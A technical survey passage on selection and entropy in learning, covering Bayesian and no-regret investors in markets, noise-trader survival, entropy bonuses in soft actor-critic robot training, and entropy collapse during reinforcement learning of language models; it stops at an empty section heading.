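Investors usually have to learn the probabilities. Easley and colleagues compare two kinds of learner. A Bayesian starts with a list of possible models and a weight for each, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and divides its money according to the resulting forecast. A no-regret learner makes no assumptions about how outcomes are generated and tries to keep its regret low. Regret here is the total log growth it would have earned by dividing its money in the best fixed proportions, chosen with hindsight, minus the total it did earn. Regret counts as low if it grows more slowly than time, so that the average per period goes to zero.

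All investors share the same hindsight benchmark, so if two investors start with equal wealth, the logarithm of their wealth ratio at any date equals the difference between their regrets. Easley and colleagues conclude that an investor survives if and only if its regret stays within some constant of every competitor's. Even the exact investor has some regret, about half a nat on average with two states, because the observed frequency of booms differs from 70% by chance.

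A Bayesian with the true model on a finite list meets this condition. If it gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it invests as if it had divided its money equally among three accounts at the start and managed each according to one model forever. The account managed with the true model grows as fast as an exact investor's wealth, so the Bayesian always has at least a third as much as an exact investor who started with the same amount. Another Bayesian that also considers 0.5 starts with a quarter of its money in the true model's account. Both survive, and if they started equally rich, the first Bayesian's share of their combined wealth settles at 57% and the second's at 43%.

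The counting formula from Brennan and colleagues' model of AI agents, (1 + k)/(2 + n), does worse. It corresponds to Bayesian learning with every probability between 0 and 1 on the list. The loss per period shrinks toward zero, but the total loss grows like half the logarithm of the number of periods. If exactly 70% of periods are booms, an investor who uses the formula has 11% as much wealth as the exact investor after 100 periods, 1.1% after 10,000 and 0.11% after a million.

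Standard no-regret methods for investors have the same weakness. Easley and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret keeps growing vanishes when competing with a Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the true one. This holds even if the regret grows at most logarithmically, which computer scientists usually count as a success. When two learners both have logarithmic regret, the one whose regret is a larger multiple of the logarithm also vanishes.

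### How small errors ruin a Bayesian

The Bayesian's advantage depends on having the true model on its list. Otherwise, it converges on the nearest model and loses a fixed amount of growth every period, so any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. In one simulation by Easley and colleagues, the true probability was 0.7 and the Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its rival learned by trial and error and had 0.7 on its list instead of 0.8. The Bayesian quickly settled on 0.8 and held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 periods. In the second half of the million-period run, the rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

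Errors in updating can also be fatal. Suppose the Bayesian has two models, one of them true, and each period it slightly misjudges how much weight to give the latest evidence relative to what it believed before. Its log odds in favour of the true model then follow

new log odds = (1 − η) × old log odds + (1 + η) × new evidence,

where η is h or −h with equal probability. The errors average zero, but one in each direction multiplies the old evidence by (1 − h)(1 + h) = 1 − h², which is less than 1. With h = 0.1, the typical weight of an old observation halves about every 138 periods. The learner forgets, as Sato and colleagues' agents do, so chance events keep moving its beliefs. Easley and colleagues prove that for any h above zero the beliefs never settle and regret grows in proportion to time.

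Growth in proportion to time can still be extremely slow. If the models are 0.7 and 0.6, and 0.7 is true, the learner favours the wrong model about 3% of the time at h = 0.1, but less than once in a billion periods at h = 0.01. These are rough estimates that treat the log odds as a continuous random walk. At h = 0.01, a market would probably close long before the Bayesian lost a noticeable share of its wealth.

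### Keeping unlikely models alive

The problem for a perfect Bayesian is instead that it can adapt slowly when the world changes. Suppose the probability of a boom is 0.7 for 1,000 periods and 0.3 after that, and the Bayesian considers only those two models. On average, each of the first 1,000 periods adds 0.339 to the log odds in favor of 0.7, and each later period subtracts the same amount. The Bayesian therefore needs about another 1,000 periods to give the two models equal weight, and it invests according to the wrong one for nearly all that time.

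As a remedy, Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every model's weight after the update in period t, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. In period 1,000, this keeps the neglected model's weight from falling much below one in a million, so the learner recovers in about 40 periods. The added weight has the same effect as mutation in a population.

The addition has to shrink over time, because a constant one would distort the investor's shares forever, and even a small permanent loss is enough to make an investor vanish. An addition of 1/t² fades fast enough that, with high probability, regret stays bounded as long as the probabilities don't change. If they do change, regret grows with the number of changes times the logarithm of time. In the example, a rival who knew about the change in advance would gain up to about 14 nats on the regularized learner, which would leave the learner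 with roughly a millionth of the rival's wealth. The ordinary Bayesian would fall about 339 nats behind the same rival.

This doesn't help if the true model was never on the list. For that case, Easley and colleagues have the Bayesian run a no-regret learner alongside and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian's own results fall too far behind. The allowed gap grows roughly with the square root of time, so bad luck alone rarely triggers the switch. The method limits the damage from a bad list, but it doesn't guarantee survival against a rival who knows the true model.

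### Noise traders and the risk they create

Many people trade on rumours and hunches, and they don't seem to be disappearing. Albert Kyle used the term "noise trader" in 1985 for uninformed people who trade at random, and Fischer Black used it a year later for people who mistake meaningless signals for information. Each model in which such traders persist drops some part of the complete-market set-up.

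*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989; journal version 1990) drops the assumption that traders live forever and reinvest their winnings. In its model, traders buy when young and sell when old. Two assets pay the same certain dividend r. The first always costs 1, while the price of the second depends on demand. Each generation of noise traders misjudges the second asset's next price by a random amount with mean m and variance v.

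Rational traders know that the dividend is safe, but they have to sell to the next generation, which may be gloomier than their own. That risk keeps them from betting heavily against the noise traders, and it lowers the asset's price. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the cheap asset and collect more of the reward for bearing a risk that they create themselves. With n for their share of the population and k for how much traders dislike risk, their average return exceeds that of rational traders by

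m − (1 + r)²(m² + v)/(k n v).

The first term, m, is the gain noise traders get from holding more of the asset. The m² reflects the higher price that their own optimism makes them pay. The v reflects bad timing, since they buy most when other noise traders have already pushed the price up. Friedman's argument is about this bad timing, which is one of several effects here. The denominator contains the risk that holds rational traders back. Noise traders who are pessimistic on average always earn less than rational traders, and so do those who are wildly optimistic.

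Whether the noise traders persist depends on what newcomers imitate. If newcomers copy whichever strategy recently had the higher return, noise traders dwindle when they are below a certain share of the population and spread when they are above it. If the dividend is also risky, their expected long-run share stays above zero in every version of the model with slow imitation. But if newcomers look at how satisfied earlier traders were, given the risk they bore, the noise traders nearly disappear. De Long and colleagues warn that their result concerns average returns, not survival. A noise trader's wealth might have a high average only because of a small chance of enormous riches, like the population that doubles or shrinks to a third.

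### When prices do not respond

A later paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991), addresses survival directly. It keeps reinvestment but drops the assumption that trades affect prices. Its noise traders misjudge how variable returns are and can, with probability close to one, end up with nearly all the wealth.

An error can help a trader's wealth grow. Suppose a risky asset returns 6 percentage points a year more than a safe one on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A rational but fairly cautious investor, who accepts slower growth in return for less volatile wealth, might put 37.5% of their wealth into it. An equally cautious trader who thinks the variance is half its true size would put in 75%. Wealth grows fastest at 150%, using borrowed money, so the mistaken trader is closer to the maximum. If both save everything,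 the mistake adds about 0.014 nats a year to the growth rate, and after a century the mistaken trader is typically four times as rich as the rational one.

Blume and Easley object that these traders aren't really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might profit from that.

### Influence without survival

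Friedman's argument assumes that traders who lose their wealth also lose their influence on prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) drops that assumption and finds that irrational traders can affect prices substantially even when their wealth is negligible. Such traders bet on extreme outcomes, which are very unlikely, but what people will pay for protection against them can still be a large part of an asset's current price.

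The conditions for survival also change if the economy can grow without limit, because Blume and Easley's formula assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later found that survival depends on how a trader's forecast errors compare with traders' attitudes to risk. Traders' effect on prices depends on how much their shares of total consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are.

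### Missing markets and costly information

If traders can't bet on every outcome, accurate beliefs can be a disadvantage. In an example from Blume and Easley, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that saving now earns them little, so they consume more and save less. This is the best choice for them, but it shrinks their share of total wealth until they vanish. The difference in saving can be small. If both groups earned the same return, and the optimists reinvested 96% of their wealth each period while the rational traders reinvested 94%, the ratio of the optimists' wealth to the rational traders' would grow about eightfold over 100 periods.

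Complete markets would let the rational traders bet against the optimists directly. The exact investor in the boom-and-slump market takes the others' wealth through such bets, without having to save more than they do.

Accuracy may also cost more than it is worth. For a trader who would otherwise use shares of 60% and 40%, knowing the exact probability in the boom-and-slump market is worth at most 2.1% of wealth per period. If that knowledge costs 3% of wealth per period, the less accurate trader takes over, just as the noisy commuter could outcompete a fully informed rival. Blume and Easley cite a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders don't vanish.

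### Traders who need each other

In the complete market, prices cancel out of every comparison, so the outcome between two investors doesn't depend on who else is trading. In October 2026, Zhang, in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, dropped this property. Zhang's small model divides traders into disciplined ones and ones who follow emotions or rules of thumb, and their shares follow the replicator equation. With x for the share of disciplined traders, the fitness of each type in the main example is

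- disciplined: 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4
- rule of thumb: 1 + 0.6x

Disciplined traders do better when there are many mistakes to exploit, but their methods cost 0.4. Rule-of-thumb traders do better when disciplined traders keep prices sensible and are ready to trade. The two types are equally fit at x = 0.375, and the market moves to that mix whenever both are present at the start.

Cheaper AI trading would lower the cost of discipline. If that cost fell to zero, disciplined traders would make up 62.5% of the market. Rule-of-thumb traders would disappear only if discipline cost at least 0.6 less than their own methods.

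These results follow directly from the assumption that each type benefits from the other. Zhang's model contains no prices or trades, so it can't show whether rule-of-thumb traders would gain enough from better prices to make up for what they lose to disciplined traders. Blume and Easley had already complained that economists who study imitation in markets tend to use the replicator equation because it is familiar from game theory, without evidence that traders imitate each other that way.

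If each type instead harms the other, the mixed market becomes a tipping point. In Zhang's second example, a market that starts with more than 37.5% disciplined traders ends with only disciplined traders, and one that starts with fewer ends with none. Zhang suggests that AI could push markets in this direction if many traders used similar models and data, and compares this to August 2007, when many quantitative funds crowded into similar strategies.

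## Robots trained with an entropy bonus

A robot's choices change what it can do next, whereas a trader in the market models faces the same kind of choice each period, even after a mistake. A drone that tilts too far may have no action left that will save it, while one that stays level has many. An entropy bonus at every step therefore affects which situations a robot seeks out, as well as how randomly it acts in each.

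Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) trains robots with an entropy bonus. Brian Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy principle in 2008 to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and Ziebart's 2010 thesis set out the general framework. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues turned this framework into a practical algorithm for continuous movements in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The algorithm, usually called SAC, became one of the most popular in the field.

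### Counting future choices

The robot's policy π gives a probability for each action a in each state s. MaxEnt RL looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ))],

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor just below 1, and the sum runs over all future steps t. Two equations give the values of actions and states in the solution:

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]
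- V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The value Q(s,a) of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state s′, discounted by γ. The value V(s) of a state is the optimal value of a single softmax choice among its actions. These two definitions form the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation instead sets V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). The robot chooses by the softmax rule, using Q values that already include future entropy. One can solve the equations by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly computing Q from V, then V from Q. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

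Suppose a robot can enter a room with one useful action, worth 1, or a room with four, worth 0.9 each. At α = 0.1, the first room has a soft value of 1 and the second a soft value of 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 4 = 1.039. Without discounting, the robot picks the second room 60% of the time. If it applied softmax to rewards without counting later entropy, it would pick the first room 73% of the time.

### How soft actor-critic learns

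A robot arm can apply any torque within a range, so its actions can't be listed and the sums over them become integrals. SAC approximates the solution with neural networks. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the main parts. One network, the actor, produces a bell curve over actions, which another function squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. Two other networks, the critics, each estimate Q.

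The robot acts and stores what happened in a memory. The algorithm then draws old experiences from the memory and moves each critic's estimate towards

r + γ [Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)],

where a′ is an action drawn from the current actor, and Q is the lower of the two critics' estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the actor to raise Q − α ln π on average. The term −α ln π is the entropy bonus, since its average over the actor's choices is αH.

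Setting α by hand requires knowing the scale of the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) presents a version of SAC that tunes α automatically. The engineer picks a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the actor's entropy is below the target and lowers it when above. If the engineer multiplies all rewards by ten, the tuned α should be about ten times as high. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that SAC with this tuning mainly serves to solve the task, and the paper adds a separate incentive to explore.

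### Exploration and smoother learning

Researchers usually give three reasons for the bonus: exploration, easier optimization and robustness. A robot that keeps varying its actions is less likely to settle on the first thing that works. In one test in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. SAC found the way round, but proximal policy optimization (PPO), run without an entropy bonus, got stuck in front of the wall, where it earned some reward for being nearer the goal. PPO's actions also became less and less varied.

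But random actions do not always produce useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies an agent that seeks only entropy, both in its own actions and in what happens next. In the paper's five-state example, one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. This agent's best policies take that action only a third of the time, because the other actions lead to just as much variety.

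Optimization becomes easier because small changes in the estimated values of actions cause only small changes in behaviour. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99, and the estimates then swap, a robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate switches from the first action to the second. At α = 0.1, the softmax robot goes from taking the first action 52.5% of the time to 47.5%.

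### Which disturbances the guarantee covers

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves two results about robustness. The first concerns errors in the reward, modeled as an adversary who sees the robot's policy and then changes the rewards within certain limits. Apart from a constant, the policy's worst-case reward equals its MaxEnt objective, so training with the bonus finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

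In the paper's example, two actions are worth 2 and 1, and α = 1. The adversary may cut one reward if it raises the other enough that exp(cut) averages at most 1 over the two actions, counting a raise as a negative cut. If a robot always takes the first action, the adversary can cut its reward by ln 2, leaving 1.31. The softmax robot takes the first action 73% of the time, and the adversary's best response makes both actions worth 1.62, so the robot earns 1.62. The bonus therefore protects the robot against an adversary who targets its most frequent action, but lowers its reward from 2 to 1.73 if the rewards don't change.

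The second result, which is weaker and has more conditions, concerns changes in how the environment responds, such as a heavier load or a displaced object. It gives a lower bound on performance only if the robot trains on a pessimistic reward instead of the intended one. The pessimistic reward is the logarithm of the intended reward, divided by the length of the episode, plus the entropy of the next state. The bound holds as long as the adversary's changes to the environment, averaged over the situations the robot visits, stay within a limit. This limit is higher when the policy has more entropy. Eysenbach and Levine did not show that the bound covers the sets of disturbances that control engineers normally use.

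The researchers used ordinary tasks in their experiments. On a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Only the MaxEnt robot still succeeded when the displacement was 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither method succeeded beyond that. In another test, they moved a puck mid-episode, and only the robot with the largest α coped with larger shifts.

A robot may not need to value future entropy to get these results. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022, *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*) trained SAC and a variant, SACLite, in which the bonus affects the current choice but not the value of future states. They tested both with an obstacle that neither had seen in training. SAC scored 9.46 and SACLite scored 9.68; the best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. This was only one simple navigation task, but it suggests that random choice at each step can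 make a robot robust even if its value estimates leave out entropy.

### An entropy trap

Zhang and colleagues built a small problem in which adding entropy to the values leads the agent to learn a worse policy. Actions are numbers from −1 to 1. From the starting state, any negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent therefore earns the most by first choosing a negative action and then one between −0.1 and 0.1.

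With α = 1, the soft value of the good state is

ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.609,

where 0.2 is the width of the successful band and 1.8 the width of the rest. The soft value of the bad state is ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.307. After discounting by 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, as in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The bad state scores higher because all its actions are equally good, so the agent can collect the maximum entropy there. A low, broad option beats a high, narrow one, as in survival of the flattest.

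An exact softmax agent would go to the bad state 57% of the time. Although it would act almost perfectly in the good state, its average reward would be about −0.15, worse than if it had chosen between the two states by flipping a coin. SAC did even worse, going to the bad state almost every time. Its actor has only one bell curve, which must centre on one side or the other and also fits the narrow band poorly. With the curves SAC learned, the values were −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the bad one. PPO learned to choose the good state.

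The trap disappears if α is below 2/ln 10 (about 0.87), because the difference of 2 in reward then outweighs the difference in entropy. It also disappears if the penalty for missing the band is less than about 2.2, because the agent can then vary its actions somewhat in the good state without losing too much reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would also remove it, since that is equivalent to lowering α to 0.1.

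Zhang and colleagues also prove in general that adding suitable extra states to any problem with continuous actions can make the MaxEnt agent follow any policy, even the worst, without changing which policy earns the most reward. The proof relies on a specially built environment, so it doesn't show how common traps are. Pitis notes that when the number of actions n is finite, the bonus can lower the total discounted reward by at most α ln n/(1 − γ). With continuous actions there is no such limit, because the band of successful actions can be arbitrarily narrow, and each halving of its width lowers the good state's value by another α ln 2.

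### Cars, quadrotors and a robot dog

The same conflict can arise when a machine must act precisely to avoid losing control. Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO in six simulated environments. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a small four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC did better at the other three tasks, which were getting round the wall, swinging up a two-link arm and making a one-legged robot hop.

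At one moment in the vehicle task, the car was about to leave the track, and only a small set of actions, which combined braking with steering back, would have saved it. A critic trained on the same experience without the entropy bonus identified that set. SAC's critic rated a broad region of other actions higher, and the car steered further off. The quadrotor gave too little upward thrust and lost height. SAC learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor model in which the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch.

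SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison between them can't show that the bonus was to blame. A better test changes only the bonus. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of SAC that uses the critic without the bonus wherever the two critics disagree strongly. Higher scores are better:

| Version of SAC | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α of 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
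| Automatically tuned α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Ignores the bonus where critics disagree | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

Ignoring the bonus in those states nearly halved the quadrotor's losses but made little difference to the hopping robot. The vehicle results are weaker evidence for the same effect because scores varied so much between runs. Automatic tuning helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor. It sets a single α for all states, whereas these tasks need precise actions at a few critical moments and allow varied actions elsewhere.

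Engineers who build real robots have mostly chosen methods without the MaxEnt objective. According to Zhang and colleagues, most recent work on learned robot control uses PPO or similar methods, often combined with imitation. They mention the amount of computing required and ease of customization among the reasons, so the preference isn't based on entropy alone.

### The units of action

The entropy of a continuous action depends on the units used to measure it. An action spread evenly over a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is 0.693 for a range from −1 to 1 but −1.609 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Entropy can therefore be negative, which never happens with a finite list of actions.

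Changing the units adds the same constant to the bonus at every step. In the trap, this shifts both states' values equally and leaves the agent's preference unchanged. Stretching part of the range can change the preference. If an engineer redesigned the controls so that the successful band took up half the range, the good state's value would rise to 1 before discounting and the agent would choose it. Pitis points out that SAC measures entropy in the coordinates the engineer chooses, so the choice of coordinates is part of the agent's objective.

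The constant also matters if the episode can end, because the robot then stops collecting the bonus. At α = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, acting at random forever earns a total discounted bonus of 6.9 per joint with the wider range and −16.1 with the narrower one. Changing the units can therefore change whether the bonus leads a robot to prolong an episode or cut it short.

### When carrying on is worth 13.9

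Now take a robot with four actions, none of which earns any reward. At α = 0.1, choosing among them at random gives a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 per step. With a discount of 0.99, a hundred such steps' worth adds up to 13.9 units of reward. (This is also Pitis's limit on how much reward the bonus can cost the agent.)

This endless stretch is worth 13.7 after one step's discount. Suppose the robot has one chance, before entering it, to end the episode for a reward. If the reward is 13, the robot ends the episode about once in 1,400 times. If the reward is 14, it does so 94% of the time. If the robot can instead end the episode at any step, it can collect the bonus while it waits, so the reward must reach 15.9 before ending is even as likely as each of the other four actions.

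Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation and demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. A tenth of its action range moves it right and the rest moves it left. At α = 0.2, random actions earn a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 or so for each step it doesn't finish. SAC hardly ever reached the right end with α fixed. It eventually did when α was tuned automatically, but more slowly than SACLite. SAC had no such difficulty when the task was changed so that reaching the final position no longer ended the episode.

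A simulated two-legged walker earned reward for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. After about a million training steps, it began doing the splits, which kept it from falling and let it collect the entropy bonus until the time limit. The bonus had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million the walker still had trouble unlearning the habit.

The effect can be useful when the ending is a failure. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that must walk past a cliff. Next to the edge, one of its four actions is fatal, so a safe agent has less entropy available there. At higher α, the agent walks further from the edge and takes longer. They found a similar margin in a pendulum rewarded for leaning, which leaned less and withstood stronger disturbances to its actions when trained at higher α. But at high α,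 some of their hopping robots learned to stand still.

### Valuing choice and wanting to survive

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) removed the reward. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent only maximizes the entropy of its future path, with separate weights on its actions and on the states that follow. Death has zero value because it leaves the agent with a single option forever. They trained a simulated four-legged robot using SAC with all rewards set to zero, and it learned to stay upright, walk, jump and spin. When they added food and the possibility of starving, the robot went straight to the food and then wandered away.

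*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calls such behaviour life-preserving, but it differs from the behaviour of an agent whose goal is survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained agents that received a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, far from any fatal angle, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side and came close to the limits. If the second weight was positive, the occupancy agent also spent more time in a part of the track where its controls sometimes failed, which could shorten its life considerably.

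Massiani and colleagues' cliff grid also shows the difference. The agent can never leave the target squares, where all four actions remain available but none has any effect. An agent that maximizes only entropy still heads for those squares if it starts nearby, because its objective rewards choosing at random even between actions that do nothing.

Pitis interprets the bonus this way. Suppose four actions are each worth 1. The situation is worth 1 if chance picks the action for the agent, but at α = 0.1 its soft value is 1.139 if the agent picks at random, even though the outcomes are the same. Pitis calls the difference an option premium, and says that choosing between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations means deciding whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

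The premium also makes each option add to the value of the situation. Removing an action that the agent takes with probability p lowers that value by −α ln(1 − p). The agent from the first worked example goes right 12% of the time at α = 0.5. Losing that option lowers its value from 1.063 to 1, although going right is always the worse choice. An agent that uses the ordinary Bellman equation would give up no reward to keep the option.

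Pitis argues that an agent that makes its own choices can change them when it learns something new. That is a good reason to keep options open in an uncertain world. But the soft Bellman equation adds the same bonus when there is nothing left to learn, and Pitis acknowledges that the axioms assume choice is valuable without explaining why.

### Designing rewards around the bonus

The simplest remedy is to make finishing more rewarding than continuing. In the chain, a penalty above 0.14 per step would have outweighed the bonus. In the four-action example, an engineer could instead add 13.9 to the reward for finishing, which is the bonus the robot would have earned by continuing to choose at random. But if the task requires precise actions, the robot earns little entropy bonus while working, and the extra 13.9 gives it a reason to stop early. Automatic tuning also changes α during training,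 so a fixed correction soon becomes too large or too small.

Unlike the entropy bonus, a KL penalty towards a uniform policy doesn't reward a robot for having many options. The two lead to the same behaviour in a single choice, but not when an episode can end, because under the penalty even a robot that acts at random earns nothing by continuing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with this penalty and no reward acts at random, even next to a fatal state.

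Yu and colleagues recommend changing the algorithm. Their SACZero subtracts the running average of the bonus, so that on average the bonus neither encourages nor discourages ending an episode. SACLite leaves future entropy out of the values. Both solved the chain and avoided the lasting splits. Over a wide range of robot tasks, SACLite did about as well as SAC or better, including on grasping and pushing tasks, where episodes never ended early. In those tasks, the changing bonus seems to have disturbed SAC's learning in other ways.

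Leaving future entropy out should also remove the safety margin that Massiani and colleagues found, because their robots avoided the edge to preserve future choices. An engineer who wants to keep that margin needs a penalty for failure that rises with the temperature, α. If the robot can keep acting after a failure, the entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty once α is high enough. If failure ends the episode, the lost bonus acts as an additional penalty. Massiani and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough penalty, a robot that always takes its most probable action stays safe. Engineers often deploy robots this way, so a robot trained with a lot of randomness may not act randomly at all once deployed.

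## Language models that lose or keep their variety in training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even before reinforcement learning starts, the model gives some probability to a vast number of answers to any question. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. Since the total probability is fixed, the other answers become less likely, just as some types in a population lose share when others gain it. This can happen to correct answers as well as wrong ones.

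Researchers have studied this mostly on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and programming problems. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

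### From advantages to the replicator equation

Treat each possible answer a as a single choice with a score z(a), and let its probability π(a) be proportional to exp(z(a)). If training changes the scores by small amounts Δz(a), the probabilities change by approximately

Δπ(a) = π(a) [Δz(a) − average Δz],

where the average weights each answer by its probability. Under a natural policy gradient, which allows for the fact that equal changes in scores can have very unequal effects on probabilities, each score rises by η times the answer's advantage A(a). Substituting this gives

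Δπ(a) = η π(a) [A(a) − Ā],

which is the replicator equation with advantage as fitness.

Because the changes in probability sum to zero, entropy changes by −Σ Δπ(a) ln π(a), or

ΔH = −η Cov(ln π, A).

Entropy falls when likelier answers tend to have higher advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They found that the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the models tended to be right when they were confident. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the formula on tokens in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding one failed run.

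Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 60% of the time, a rarer correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 30%. The advantages, if not divided by the standard deviation, are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, and the covariance is 0.092. Under the natural gradient, the two correct answers are equally fit, so they keep their 6 to 1 ratio while the wrong answer disappears. Entropy drops from 0.898 to 0.410 nats, although the model loses no variety among its correct answers.

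An ordinary policy gradient multiplies each change in score by the answer's probability, so the score of the common correct answer rises six times as fast as that of the rarer one. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the common correct answer is about 33 times as likely as the rarer one, up from six times at the start. Sampling adds another risk, because at the start a group of eight answers has a 43% chance of not containing the rarer correct one, and training can then reinforce only the common one.

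Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, worked out how each token affects entropy under GRPO. Rewarding a common token lowers entropy and rewarding a sufficiently rare one raises it, while penalizing them does the opposite. These effects would cancel on average if rewards were unrelated to how common a token was, but common tokens make up most of any successful answer. As entropy falls, the rare tokens that could restore it also appear less often.

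### How fast entropy collapses

Researchers usually log token entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over all positions in its answers. Whole answers can still vary a lot when token entropy is low. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has 10 nats of entropy, as much as a choice among about 22,000 equally likely texts.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and took no steps to control entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They fitted the relationship between the two with the curve

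accuracy = b − a exp(H),

where a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. According to the curve, a model that has gone from 0.6 to 0.1 nats has already made 87% of the improvement that was available to it at 0.6.

One reason for the plateau is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, since every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a hard question once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones about 8% of the time. If its successful approach becomes ten times rarer, that falls to 0.8%.

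The curve does not show that models must lose entropy to become accurate. In runs without entropy control, entropy falls while accuracy rises, so the two would fit a smooth curve even if neither caused the other. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found that their final rankings by entropy and by accuracy did not match, though small differences in the rankings mean little with only one run per method and model size. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its two models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test, so very low entropy does not always ruin a model.

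### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

The obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus with weight α to the training objective. Under the natural gradient, this subtracts α ln π(a) from each answer's advantage, which gives

ΔH = η [α Var(ln π) − Cov(ln π, A)].

Entropy holds steady only if α equals the covariance divided by the variance, which is the slope of a regression of advantage on log probability. That slope depends on the questions and changes as the model learns. In the example with three answers, the slope starts at 0.29. If the probabilities of the two correct answers stay at a ratio of 6 to 1, the slope falls to 0.14 when the error rate reaches 3% and to 0.03 when it reaches 0.3%. A weight that is too small to stop the early fall in entropy can therefore be large enough to raise entropy later.

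A large vocabulary makes the entropy weight α harder to choose. Suppose one token out of 100,000 has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. At α = 0.05, softmax picks the right token 99.98% of the time. At α = 0.1, it picks the right token only 18% of the time, because the tiny probabilities of the wrong tokens add up.

The company Mistral ran into this problem while developing its first reasoning model. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters on two sets of problems, using the same bonus weight for both. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics alone, but rose sharply when it trained on mathematics and code together. A difference in slope between the two sets could explain this.

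Both failures can also occur in one project. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a search agent on one or a few graphics processors. In the first version, entropy collapsed at step 30, and in the next two it exploded.

### Changing the clip

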